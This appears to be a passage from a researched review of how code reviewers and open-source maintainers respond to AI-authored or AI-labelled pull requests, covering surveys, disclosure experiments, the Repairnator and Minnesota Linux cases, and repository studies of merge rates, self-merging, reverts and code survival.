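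Other answers are consistent with reviewers being better at finding problems in work labelled as AI-produced. When checking complicated logic, 65.0% of respondents would run or inspect the tests for an AI-authored change, compared with 52.1% for a human-authored one. The share who would rewrite part of the logic themselves rose from 11.1% to 20.5%. Respondents chose about three methods in each case, but for AI-authored changes they put more emphasis on checks they could carry out themselves.

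Reviewers were also less willing to approve AI-authored changes on the basis of tests. For human-authored changes, 41.0% most often approved once tests covered the risky behaviour, compared with 23.8% for AI-authored ones. The share who wanted to reason through all the critical cases themselves was 28.5% for human-authored changes and 55.2% for AI-authored ones. Their greater use of tests is consistent with relying on them less, since an AI-written test can pass without checking the behaviour that matters.

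Respondents were less willing to accept a change without further explanation if it was written by AI rather than a human. This was true for all eight kinds of change in the survey, and the difference was largest for refactoring. The share who were likely or very likely to accept the change fell from 85.4% to 66.9% for documentation and from 79.5% to 61.5% for additional tests. For security-sensitive code, it fell only from 8.4% to 5.4%, mainly because few people would accept such code from a human without an explanation either.

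Rahman and colleagues treat these gaps as upper bounds, partly because the AI question always came second. The questions about trust and doubt came in the same order, and seeing both versions together may have encouraged people to answer them differently. Respondents also drew on their experience of real pull requests, where AI-authored work may have been worse or have come from strangers. The survey therefore measures the effect of the AI label mixed with differences in quality and in who submitted the work.

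Respondents may also have understated how harshly they treat AI work. Asked about newcomers who seem to submit AI-assisted work without any commitment to the project, only 12.6% said they would close pull requests that looked like unmodified AI output, although this is the most common countermeasure in projects' written AI policies. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a wish to appear fair may partly explain this discrepancy. If so, the gaps in the survey are probably larger than the effect of the label, but they could be smaller.

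The respondents in *Plausible Is Not Enough* did not give stricter answers about AI on every question. Missing or weak tests were chosen as a reason to stop reviewing by 47.7% for a human-authored pull request and by 46.9% for an AI-authored one. About half of respondents also kept the same main criterion for approving both. These answers suggest that they weren't simply saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

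### Stated and measured behaviour

Reviewers can underestimate or overestimate how much a label changes the way they review. In the experiment by Khojah and colleagues, 20 of the 32 participants said that they had reviewed labelled and unlabelled code in the same way, but they tended to give the labelled parts some extra attention, apparently without intending to. Many participants said that they had been more thorough with labelled code, but the eye tracker showed only that they had spent longer on it.

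The other 12 participants said they had looked for different things in the labelled code, depending on how much they trusted AI. Those who trusted it expected the logic to be correct and concentrated on readability and consistency with the rest of the project, while those who distrusted it concentrated on the logic. The same label could therefore make one reviewer more likely to find a logical error and another less likely, and an average across reviewers would hide both effects.

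The survey and the label experiments also appear to disagree. Most survey respondents said they demand more evidence from AI-authored work, but Singh and colleagues and Butler and colleagues found no detectable effect of the label on decisions or on ratings of the code. The other influences on the survey answers may explain much of this difference. Suspicious reviewers in the experiments may also have resolved their doubts by checking carefully, since the code was short enough to check fairly completely in a few minutes. The survey question about blocking, by contrast, concerned reviewers who have no time to resolve their doubts.

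If this explanation is right, labels should affect verdicts most when changes are large and reviewers are busy. Agarwal and colleagues propose that a heavy workload makes reviews shallower. A maintainer who is suspicious of AI work but lacks time to examine it more closely may apply a stricter standard for accepting it. Singh and colleagues did not find a stronger label effect for complex code, which is some evidence against this prediction, but their participants were judging small revisions. None of these experiments varied reviewers' workload.

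The extra attention may also fade as AI labels become common, because reviewers could stop noticing a label that appears on nearly every change (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026). The laboratory participants saw a prominent label on only part of the code, which is probably when a label attracts the most attention.

### Reasons for the extra scrutiny

Rahman and colleagues asked an open-ended question about what makes AI-authored pull requests harder to approve. Because the question was worded as if they were harder, it is not surprising that 158 of the 225 people who answered said they were. *Plausible Is Not Enough* reports that 40.5% of the 158 cited AI's lack of knowledge of the project, such as its past decisions and unwritten rules. Unclear intent and the lack of an accountable owner came next, at 29.7% each, followed by code that looks right but is wrong, at 29.1%.

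Ownership was the only listed reason for pausing a review that was clearly more common for AI-authored work (29.3%) than for human-authored work (14.6%). When respondents chose the information that would help them most, 33.9% wanted the submitter to state that they could explain and maintain an AI-authored change, compared with 16.3% for a human-authored change. A named maintainer was about equally popular for both (12.6% for AI-authored changes and 13.8% for human-authored ones).

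A reviewer may be right to reject a patch because it has no owner, even if the code has no faults. Someone will have to fix the code when the software around it changes, and without an owner that job falls to the maintainers. This reason is much weaker when a named colleague has used AI as a tool, as in the experiment by Butler and colleagues.

The lack of an accountable author also puts more responsibility on the reviewer. A reviewer who approves a colleague's change can rely partly on that colleague's judgement and ask for help if something breaks. If nobody understands the code, the reviewer who approved it may be the only person who can be expected to defend it. This may be why so many respondents wanted to work through the critical cases in AI-authored changes themselves.

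Reviewers normally compare what a code change does with what its author meant it to do. Agarwal and colleagues propose that when AI has written the code and nobody has recorded its purpose, reviewers have to work it out themselves, which makes them slower and less likely to spot errors. Asking the submitter may not help, because they may not know why the AI wrote the code that way. In the survey, 70.9% of respondents would ask the author to clarify complicated logic in a human-authored change, but only 50.0% would ask the person who had prompted the AI.

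More detailed disclosure could reduce this problem. In the experiment by Khojah and colleagues, some reviewers saw the prompt and could check the code against its stated intent. An AI label alone does not allow this. Some survey respondents also wanted a summary of which parts AI had generated and which a person had edited. For AI-authored changes, 35.6% chose this summary as one of the most useful things to receive, compared with 11.7% for human-authored changes.

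Many reviewers also resent the effort of checking. AI has made code much quicker to produce, but a person still has to read it. One respondent quoted in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* considered it unfair for AI to save the author ten minutes but take up an hour of the reviewer's time. Of the 128 people who gave usable answers about effort, 57.0% said they put more into a review when the contributor had visibly put work into the change. When they saw little human work in the code, 45.3% said they audited it for safety and were less interested in teaching the contributor.

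A label can therefore harm a contributor without directly affecting the reviewer's verdict. Someone who gets a short checklist instead of a detailed explanation has less help fixing the patch, and may give up on a change that the project would eventually have accepted. Contributors can avoid some of this harm by showing that they understand their code. In the same set of answers, 60.9% accepted AI use when the contributor could explain the work, had checked it and responded to questions.

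## Real submissions with and without disclosure

In the label experiments, reviewers could not ignore a pull request and did not have to maintain the code they approved. Measuring how disclosure affects maintainers of real projects requires sending them real pull requests and telling only some of them that AI wrote the code. Sabău (2026) did this in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Investigating Agentic AI Contributions on "Good First Issues" in Open-Source Projects*, with 90 agent-written pull requests to 45 projects. As of December 2026, it appears to be the only published experiment that varies disclosure on real pull requests.

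### How Sabău ran the experiment

Each pull request addressed a "good first issue", a small task that maintainers set aside for newcomers. Sabău looked for active GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a contributor guide and at least two suitable open issues, excluding documentation and translation tasks because AI tools already did them well. By mid-February 2026, 420 projects in five programming languages qualified, and Sabău used those in Python, TypeScript and Java.

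Of the 420 projects, 164 contained instruction files for coding agents, such as AGENTS.md. Sabău calls these projects "agent-friendly" and the other 256 "standard". Fifteen standard projects and 15 agent-friendly projects each received two pull requests that disclosed the use of AI. Another 15 standard projects each received two that did not.

Sabău sorted the projects by their number of open pull requests and took them in rotation, so that each group had a similar mix of languages and workloads. But the thesis doesn't describe randomly choosing which standard projects would see the disclosure, so the groups could differ in other ways. Projects in the undisclosed group averaged 111 good first issues, compared with 32 in the disclosed group, although with so few projects this difference could be due to chance.

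GitHub Copilot, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the code and the descriptions. It had to run the relevant tests and style checks until they all passed. Sabău then read the changes, held back any that looked like a hallucination, and edited the description if necessary. In the disclosed pull requests, a line in bold stated that Copilot had generated the code and named the model. Sabău usually passed maintainers' comments to the agent, which revised the code. Because a person vetted the agent's work, its merge rate is probably higher than that of unchecked agent output.

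Sabău counted an open pull request as rejected if it had no activity for 30 days, and disregarded anything that happened later. The limit comes from earlier research in which 97% of pull requests got a first response within 30 days. This rule captures maintainers who never look at AI work, but if disclosure only makes maintainers slower, the rule will count some of the delay as rejection.

### Merges, silence and reasons for rejection

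Maintainers merged 45 of the 90 pull requests. In standard projects, they merged almost the same number with disclosure as without it.

| | Standard, disclosed | Standard, undisclosed | Agent-friendly, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 18 (60%) | 17 (57%) | 10 (33%) |
| Closed by a maintainer | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Silent for 30 days | 6 | 7 | 16 |
| Human comments | 65 | 135 | 57 |
| Human reviews | 43 | 100 | 32 |

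(Sabău's breakdown of rejection reasons lists eight silent requests in the undisclosed group, but that would give the group 31 pull requests. The overall total of 29 silent requests implies seven.)

Maintainers did not respond in 29 of the 45 failures. Lack of response also accounts for nearly all of the gap between agent-friendly and standard projects. Among the pull requests they either merged or closed, maintainers merged 75% of the disclosed ones in standard projects, 74% of the undisclosed ones and 71% of those in agent-friendly projects.

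In standard projects, undisclosed pull requests received about twice as many human comments and reviews as disclosed ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The typical pull request in both groups received one comment and one review, and most of the difference came from a few long discussions, with as many as 42 comments or 38 reviews. A real difference would fit the survey by Rahman and colleagues, in which many reviewers lost interest in teaching a contributor when they saw little human work in the code.

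Maintainers' stated reasons suggest that disclosure led them to reject some contributions. Maintainers of standard projects closed six disclosed pull requests, four of them for reasons related to AI. Two fell under a policy against mainly AI-generated work, one lacked evidence that anyone had tested the code locally, and one was passed over for a competing submission because the maintainer preferred not to take fully AI-generated code. In the agent-friendly projects, maintainers rejected two for what they saw as poorly reviewed AI code, pointing to missing tests and incorrect documentation, and closed a third as suspected AI spam after the contributor did not respond.

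AI also came up in the undisclosed group, where maintainers closed two pull requests under a rule against AI help on good first issues. They had introduced the rule after Sabău submitted the work. Another maintainer closed two because the contributor had answered design questions with more code instead of an explanation. This happened because the experiment's workflow passed questions to the agent as instructions to revise the code. The last two failed because the requirements had changed.

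Most written feedback was about whether the code worked, how well it was written, and routine matters such as failing checks. Sabău found distrust of AI in the discussion of 6 disclosed pull requests in standard projects, 5 in agent-friendly projects and 2 undisclosed ones. A maintainer who skips every AI-labelled pull request leaves no comment, so the feedback could understate how much the label matters.

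### What the null result can rule out

In standard projects, disclosed pull requests were merged 3.3 percentage points more often than undisclosed ones, a difference of one merge. With 30 pull requests in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −22 to +28 points, so the data are consistent with disclosure either greatly reducing or greatly increasing the chance of a merge.

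Even that interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 30 pull requests in each group as independent. Each group's pull requests went to only 15 projects, two per project, and a maintainer who dislikes a contributor's first pull request may well dislike the second. One maintainer in the undisclosed group closed both pull requests for the same reason. If the two outcomes in a project always matched, each group would contain 15 independent results, and the interval would run from about −32 to +39 points.

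The number of submissions needed in each group to detect a difference between two merge rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Detecting a drop from 60% to 50% requires roughly 385 submissions per group, again assuming independence. With 30 per group, the chance of detecting that drop is about 12%, and the merge rate would have to fall from 60% to about 26% for the chance to reach 80%. Detecting a four-point penalty, about the size that the best label experiments on code have not ruled out, would require roughly 2,400 submissions per group.

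A study of 770 submissions would need 385 standard projects at two pull requests each, but Sabău found only 256 that met the criteria. A study of that size would have to relax the criteria or send more pull requests to each project, which would make the results less independent.

The experiment may also have understated any penalty, because leaving out the disclosure did not stop maintainers from suspecting AI. All 90 pull requests came from one public GitHub account, at an average of about two a day, and anyone who looked at its history could have found pull requests to other projects that credited Copilot. Maintainers elsewhere also often suspect AI without a disclosure. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) covers 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI work, only 13.9% of which had disclosed AI use at the start. If half of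 the maintainers in Sabău's undisclosed group guessed correctly and reacted as they would have to a disclosure, the experiment would have measured a true penalty of 10 points as 5.

Good first issues are also an unusual test, because any penalty for AI work could be larger or smaller than on ordinary issues. Maintainers tend to be lenient with newcomers, which could reduce the penalty. But they reserve these issues partly to train people, and an agent's patch defeats that purpose even if the code is good. Sabău reports that in early 2026 a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library, closed an agent's pull request because the issue was meant for human contributors.

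### The missing fourth group

Sabău sent no undisclosed pull requests to agent-friendly projects, so the experiment cannot show how disclosure affected merging there. The 33% merge rate in those projects could mean that their maintainers react badly to disclosed AI work, or that they respond to few outsiders of any kind. If undisclosed pull requests had also succeeded 33% of the time, the type of project would be the likely explanation. If 57% had succeeded, disclosure would have lowered the merge rate by about 23 points.

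The type of project may matter. The agent-friendly projects had received an average of 1,515 pull requests since May 2025, compared with 462 and 549 in the two standard groups, and busy projects may leave more strangers waiting. Sabău found that none of these differences was statistically significant and concluded that the groups were broadly comparable, but 15 projects per group are too few to support that conclusion. The differences in size were moderately large and came close to significance before correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051 and 0.065).

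The difference in merge rates for disclosed work between agent-friendly and standard projects was only just significant (p = 0.038), but Sabău made three such comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, and the test did not account for the pairing of submissions within projects. The result is weak evidence that agent-friendly projects are harder to contribute to, and even weaker evidence on whether they penalise disclosure.

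The name "agent-friendly" may also overstate how open these projects are to AI-written contributions. An AGENTS.md file contains instructions for coding agents working on the project, and the maintainers may have written it for their own agents. A team that uses AI every day can still be unwilling to review a stranger's AI-written patch, especially if the team could have given the same issue to its own agent.

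### Repairnator's false identity

Researchers sent machine-written patches to unsuspecting developers years before coding agents became common. Repairnator, a bot that a French and Swedish research team ran in 2017 and 2018, looked for open-source Java projects whose automated tests had failed and tried to fix the fault before a human did. *Repairnator patches programs automatically* (Monperrus, Urli and colleagues, 2019) explains that the team submitted the bot's patches as "Luc Esape", an invented junior engineer in their laboratory with a GitHub account and a profile picture.

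The team wanted to show that a program could produce patches as good as a human's, and judged this by whether developers merged them. They believed that developers would hold a bot to a higher standard, so a test that disclosed the bot would measure prejudice as well as quality. Their evidence was work by Murgia and colleagues on a bot on question-and-answer websites, a setting quite different from code review.

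In the first half of 2018, Repairnator drafted 102 patches. The team proposed 12 of them to developers, who merged 5. The first was merged less than two hours after the tests failed, with the comment "Thanks for the patch!" The other seven were not merged because the owner either did not respond or requested further changes that the bot could not make.

The five merges show that some machine-written patches could pass as a person's work, but not that the disguise helped, because the team sent no comparable patches under the bot's own name. The 12 patches were also far from typical of the bot's output, because a team member had screened its patches and passed along only those that looked like a human fix.

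The disguise also caused a problem with the Eclipse Ditto project, which accepted code only from people who had signed a legal agreement, something a bot could not do. Monperrus, Urli and colleagues (2018), in *Human-competitive Patches in Automatic Program Repair with Repairnator*, ask who owns such a patch and who is responsible for it: the bot's operator, its developer or the designer of the repair algorithm. By then they had revealed Luc's real identity on each pull request, so the developers could at least find out afterwards.

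### The ethics of undisclosed tests

Experiments like these use the time of people who never agreed to take part, many of them volunteers. Sabău's 90 pull requests drew 432 human comments and reviews. At the same rate, the 770 needed to detect a ten-point drop would draw about 3,700. The projects got 45 merged fixes in return, but each good first issue an agent takes leaves one fewer for newcomers to learn from.

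The best-known dispute over such research concerned Linux. In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tried to show that an attacker could hide a security flaw in a small, apparently helpful patch. They sent patches to kernel developers from two anonymous Gmail addresses. According to the program committee of IEEE S&P (2021), a leading security conference that had accepted their paper, three of the five patches were buggy and none of those entered the kernel. The developers accepted a fourth, which was valid, and the fifth was unrelated to the study.

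Wu and Lu asked the university's ethics board for a ruling only after the conference had accepted the paper. The board decided that the work was not research on human subjects, but the committee later found that the board had received too little detail about the experiment. The committee objected to the deception, the failure to explain the study to the developers afterwards, and the risk of putting bugs into critical software. It concluded that Wu and Lu could have learned as much from an experiment on a simulated project, with much less potential for harm.

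Several people had raised concerns in November 2020, after Wu and Lu tweeted the paper's abstract. The dispute grew in April 2021, when the same research group sent more patches for an unrelated project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, announced a ban on contributions from the university, and developers began rechecking its earlier patches. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) counted 85 reviewers in the Linux Foundation's report. Wu and Lu withdrew the paper, and the University of Minnesota apologised for an "inappropriately designed" project in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

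Other LWN readers argued about whether this was an experiment on people. One objected that, by that standard, submitting an ordinary patch would count if its author later wrote a paper about it. One of the researchers who had first complained to the conference replied that wasting people's time without their consent is a harm, and that exceptions to consent need independent oversight.

Sabău's experiment was much less harmful than the Minnesota one. The patches were honest attempts to fix known issues, avoided security-sensitive code, and came from Sabău's own account. Sabău argues that maintainers expect to review outside contributions and that not all projects require contributors to disclose AI use. That defence is weaker when a project does require disclosure, because omitting it breaks a rule.

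Experiments that submit honest patches also raise a question of consent. The Linux kernel's *Researcher Guidelines*, written after the Minnesota dispute, treat developers as having consented to receive good-faith contributions, but require their explicit agreement and full disclosure for research on their behaviour. The guidelines apply only to the kernel, but by that standard both Sabău's experiment and Repairnator would have needed permission, however good the code was. Sabău's ethics discussion acknowledges that maintainers might not know they were part of a study and does not mention telling them afterwards.

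Maintainers who know in advance that someone is studying their reaction to AI may take care to be fair, which would spoil this kind of experiment. A simulated project avoids the deception, but its participants can't ignore a pull request, and most of Sabău's failed because they were ignored. Researchers could instead ask maintainers to join a study of incoming contributions without saying which pull requests belong to it or how they differ, then explain everything at the end. They could also arrange blinded review with the maintainers' consent. Either way, the maintainers who agree may be more patient with strangers' pull requests than those who refuse.

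## What repository records show

Sabău's experiment covered 90 pull requests. Public repositories hold hundreds of thousands from coding agents and record whether anyone merged them, so chance affects the results much less. But acceptance rates are hard to compare because agents and people submit different work to different projects, and the person who merges an agent's pull request is often the one who asked for it.

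### The AIDev dataset

Most studies of these records use the AIDev dataset (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which contains 932,791 pull requests from five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The pull requests come from 116,211 repositories, and the data end on 1 August 2025. A curated subset adds comments, reviews and commits for 33,596 pull requests in 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars. Nearly all the AIDev results below come from this subset.

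*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports that the AIDev dataset identifies Codex, Copilot and Cursor by their branch names, Devin and Copilot by their bot accounts, and Claude Code by a co-author line in the description. A reviewer could have seen any of these traces, though a branch name is easy to overlook. AI work without such a trace is either missing from AIDev or counted among the human pull requests that researchers use for comparison.

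Codex accounts for 87% of the full dataset and 65% of the curated subset. Claude Code accounts for about 1% of each, which is probably an underestimate because its co-author line is optional.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab checked how reliable the traces are by inspecting 325 merged agent pull requests. They found that the agent had made all the substantive changes in 67.1%, a person had made all of them in 6.2%, and both had made some in 21.8%. The rest were unclear.

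In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) removed 1,044 of the 6,618 pull requests in AIDev's human sample after finding that bots or AI agents had created many supposedly human contributions.

Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* that projects that forbid AI contributions are also largely absent from the data. The maintainers most opposed to AI work are therefore underrepresented, which could hide part of any penalty for AI authorship. The data also cover agents from mid-2025, which were much weaker than current ones, so their merge rates are little guide to how maintainers treat agent work in late 2026.

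### Merge rates for agents and people

The best human comparison comes from Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, who collected 174,567 human pull requests from the same projects and period as the curated subset. They divided the agent pull requests by whether a bot account or a person's account had opened them. Their counts give these merge rates for closed pull requests:

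| Opened by | Closed pull requests | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| A person, with no trace of an agent | 169,250 | 82.7% |
| A person, with a trace of an agent | 23,765 | 81.1% |
| A bot account | 8,596 | 55.3% |

Overall, 74.2% of agent pull requests were merged, 8.5 percentage points below the human rate. Nearly all of that gap comes from bot accounts, where AI authorship is most visible. Bias against visible AI authorship could explain this pattern, but so could differences between the agents. Only Copilot and Devin normally use bot accounts, and Copilot's abandoned public drafts lower its merge rate.

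Other studies of AIDev report quite different rates, largely because they include different pull requests:

- Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, kept only closed pull requests with a human comment, from projects with at least 500 stars. Of these 9,799 pull requests, 63.1% were merged. Codex's share fell to 41%.
- Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, left out Devin and Cursor, so Codex dominated their sample. Raida told Help Net Security for *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* that the merge rate was 81.2% when one person oversaw the work and 80.3% when several did.
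- Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, used the whole curated subset and counted the 2,312 open pull requests as unmerged. Their figures imply a rate of 71.5%, which rises to about 77% without the open ones.

The mix of agents matters because their merge rates range from about 43% for Copilot to 83% for Codex in Yu and colleagues' data. That doesn't necessarily make Codex better, since the two agents did different mixes of work. The counts in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) show that 40% of Copilot's pull requests were bug fixes, compared with 20% of Codex's.

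Comparisons between people and older, rule-based bots had similar problems. Li and colleagues review research in which bots' pull requests had lower acceptance rates and slower responses, especially when they proposed updates to a project's outside libraries. Researchers have linked this to limited trust in bots, but also to false alarms, fragile patches and the number of notifications. A maintainer who ignores one of many automated updates may dislike bots or may not need that update.

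### How a 26-point gap disappears

Yu and colleagues show that a pooled merge rate can be badly misleading. They divided the curated subset of pull requests by whether any commit had a "Co-Authored-By" line. Of the 10,764 with the line, 53.8% were merged, compared with 79.8% of the 22,832 without it.

Agents produced the pull requests in both groups, so this difference does not show a penalty for disclosing AI. On work by Copilot, Devin and Cursor, at least 99% of the lines name a person, usually the one who worked with the agent. Only Claude Code and Codex often name themselves. Yu and colleagues asked whether human involvement goes with more merges, and the raw figures suggest it goes with fewer.

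They first separated the agents:

| Agent | Share with the line | Merged with it | Merged without it | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1.2% | 78.3% | 82.6% | −4.4 |
| Copilot | 89.4% | 47.4% | 6.2% | +41.2 |
| Devin | 95.9% | 55.1% | 21.6% | +33.5 |
| Cursor | 69.8% | 66.3% | 62.7% | +3.7 |
| Claude Code | 76.7% | 60.2% | 55.1% | +5.1 |

For four of the five agents, pull requests with the line did better. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship in the combined data reverses within the groups. Codex produced about 94% of the pull requests without the line, while Copilot and Devin produced 84% of those with it, so the pooled comparison was mostly between Codex and the other two. Weighting each agent's difference by its share of all pull requests turns the 26-point deficit into an advantage of about 8 points, but only the differences for Copilot and Devin are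 statistically clear.

Differences between projects could still explain those two large gaps. Yu and colleagues therefore compared pull requests by the same agent in the same project, which was possible for 12,301 of them. Devin's advantage fell from 33.5 points to 1.6, which is indistinguishable from zero, because its work with the line had mostly gone to projects that merged more of its work anyway. Copilot's advantage remained at 36.2 points.

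Copilot's pull requests without the line were often unfinished. More than half had "[WIP]" (work in progress) in the title, and they typically contained one commit, compared with four for those with the line. Accounting for the number of commits reduced the advantage to 24.4 points. Among pull requests with several commits, it fell to 4.8 points and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.59).

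That last step is weaker evidence than the others. Only 38 of Copilot's pull requests had several commits and no co-author line, so the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 22 points or more. People who work on a patch may also add commits to it, so controlling for the number of commits could remove part of a real benefit from the estimate. Overall, there is little sign of an effect for Devin, and the question remains open for Copilot.

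Yu and colleagues also looked at whose name was on the commits, which is closer to an AI label. The merge rate was 82.0% when a person was named as both author and committer, and 47.6% when a bot was named as both. A large gap remained among pull requests from the same agent and among those with similar numbers of commits. But they don't report comparing the two within the same project, and a developer who commits an agent's work under their own name may also have the right to merge it.

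### Who merges agent-written work

A merge is evidence of reviewers' attitudes to AI only if someone other than the contributor decided to merge. Yoshioka and colleagues found that in 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, the same user submitted and merged the request, compared with 57.6% of merged human ones.

Even 77.5% probably understates the share of merged agent pull requests that were merged by the developers who requested them. Russo (2026) explains in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* that Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests through the account of the developer who started them, but Copilot and Devin have their own accounts. A developer who asks Copilot for a fix and then merges it therefore counts as a different user from the one who opened the pull request. The merge rates in Yu and colleagues' data imply that Codex, Cursor and Claude Code produced about 80%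 of the merged agent pull requests. If bot accounts rarely merge their own work, developers must have merged nearly all of this 80% themselves.

Self-merging may also explain why, among people in Gao and colleagues' data who had written none of a project's existing code, those using agents had a higher merge rate (84.8%) than those with no trace of an agent (78.4%). In this group, 87% of the merged agent pull requests had no feedback from another person, and they took an average of about four hours to merge. Many of these contributors were probably insiders. The study could have missed their earlier work because it counted only code that predated the project's first AI pull request and did not link different usernames belonging to one person.

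Russo's data support this explanation. In 317 projects with many agent and human pull requests, owners or members had started at least 43.8% of the agent ones, compared with 27.8% of the human ones. GitHub listed only 3.7% of the agent pull requests as coming from people with no formal association with the project. Russo could not identify who had started the agent for a fifth of the agent pull requests, nearly all of them Devin's.

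Many merges happened too quickly for much review. Russo found that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests in the curated subset were merged within six minutes. Merged agent pull requests with any review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours.

The gap in human review between agent and human pull requests depends on which projects are compared. Duma and colleagues found that 61.4% of agent pull requests in the curated subset had no review, and only 16% had a review involving a person. But in projects that also appeared in AIDev's human sample, people took part in reviewing 30% of agent pull requests and 31% of human ones. Gao and colleagues found a much larger gap. Among merged pull requests, 79.0% of those that people had opened with an agent's help had no feedback from another person, compared with 19.8% of human ones. A few projects full of self-merged Codex pull requests could account for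 much of this difference.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers a later period, up to June 2026, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI.

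Rejections are also poor evidence of what reviewers think of the code. Peralta and colleagues read 353 rejected agent pull requests and found a clear technical failure in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, or because they were only tests. The remaining 33.1% showed no reason. Maintainers who dislike AI contributions may have closed some of these, but developers may also have closed some while clearing out abandoned experiments.

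Russo found that rejection rates varied more between projects for agents' pull requests than for people's, as we would expect if some maintainers reject agents' work on principle while others welcome it. After accounting for the size of the change and several features of the project, the variance between projects was 2.4 times as large for agents' pull requests (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 3.5). But the size of agents' pull requests also varied more between projects, and contributors choose the size before anyone reviews the work, so some of the variation in rejection may likewise come from how people use agents. Russo could not test the effect of written AI policies, because only 7 of 316 projects had one in force when an agent's pull request arrived.

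### The outcome test for bias

Economists sometimes test for bias by looking at what happens after a decision. If a bank holds one group of borrowers to a stricter standard, those who barely qualify should default less often than those who barely qualify in other groups. Similarly, if reviewers hold AI-labelled patches to a stricter standard, the borderline ones they accept should cause fewer problems than accepted borderline patches without the label. Researchers can measure problems by how often developers revert, or undo, a patch after merging it.

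The test works for borderline patches but can fail for averages. Suppose reviewers can judge each patch's risk of a later revert, and each group below submits 100 patches, each with a risk of 1%, 6% or 10%.

| Group | Patches at 1%, 6% and 10% risk | Highest risk merged | Reverted, all merged patches | Reverted, borderline patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 80, 10, 10 | 10% | 2.4% | 10% |
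| AI label, stricter bar | 30, 50, 20 | 6% | 4.1% | 6% |
| AI label, same bar, safer work | 90, 5, 5 | 10% | 1.7% | 10% |

Under the stricter bar, reviewers reject labelled patches with a 10% risk but merge unlabelled patches with the same risk. Developers still revert merged AI work more often on average, because so much of it carries a 6% risk. Someone who looked only at the averages would conclude that reviewers had been too lenient with AI. In the last row, reviewers treat both kinds of work equally, but the AI patches are safer to begin with, so their low average revert rate could be mistaken for evidence of bias.

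Repository records rarely show which patches were borderline. To find them, researchers could look for pull requests that divided reviewers, or compare strict and lenient reviewers who were assigned patches by chance. The studies of reverts and code survival described below compare averages instead.

Closer checking of labelled work further complicates the test because it can reduce reverts even if the standard for acceptance hasn't changed. Self-merged work must be excluded because no outside reviewer applied a standard to it.

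### Reverts and surviving code

*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), by Google researchers, is the largest study of reverts. It analysed 3.52 million code changes made at a large technology company between April 2025 and April 2026. The company's tools record whether a person or AI produced each piece of text, so the study doesn't depend on anyone disclosing AI use.

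In a typical month, developers reverted AI-generated C++ changes about 0.9 times as often as human-written ones. Before they were merged, the AI changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often and received 1.92 times as many comments that the author had to resolve. They were also larger, with a median of 89 changed lines compared with 33 for human-written changes.

The combination of more demands from reviewers and fewer later reverts is better evidence that review caught serious faults than that reviewers were biased. A stricter standard for AI code would produce this pattern, but so would worse first drafts that reviewers then repaired. Larger changes also attract more comments, whoever writes them. In addition, reviewers did not necessarily see the records that the researchers used to identify AI code.

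*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The share with an AI label rose from almost nothing to about 90%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Reverts still declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-labelled change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same repository.

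In that study, AI-labelled pull requests were 5.9 points less likely to be reverts, meaning pull requests that undo earlier work. This figure doesn't measure how often AI-labelled work was itself later undone, and it may only mean that developers seldom use AI to reverse a change.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab measured how long merged code stays unmodified, following 648,959 lines in 215 AIDev projects until the end of 2025. They compared agent and human code within the same project and gave each pull request equal weight, so that a few huge ones would not decide the result. At any given time after merging, agent lines were 17% less likely to be modified than human lines (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93). When every line counted equally, the difference was not statistically significant.

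Rahman, Begoug and Shihab's later study, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), analysed the same projects in 88 ways. Code from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code lasted longer than human code in more of these analyses than chance would explain. The result for Devin depended heavily on the statistical method. When the researchers treated every line as independent, developers modified Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses. That fell to 3 when the researchers accounted for single commits that change many lines in a project.

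Other teams disagree about whether human or agent code survives longer. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab report that Popescu and colleagues found human lines survived longer than those of every agent they studied. They also report that Xia and Miller found no significant difference overall, but more bug-fixing changes to agent code. When Rahman's team applied Xia and Miller's method to its own data, the bug-fixing result depended on how the team classified the purpose of each change.

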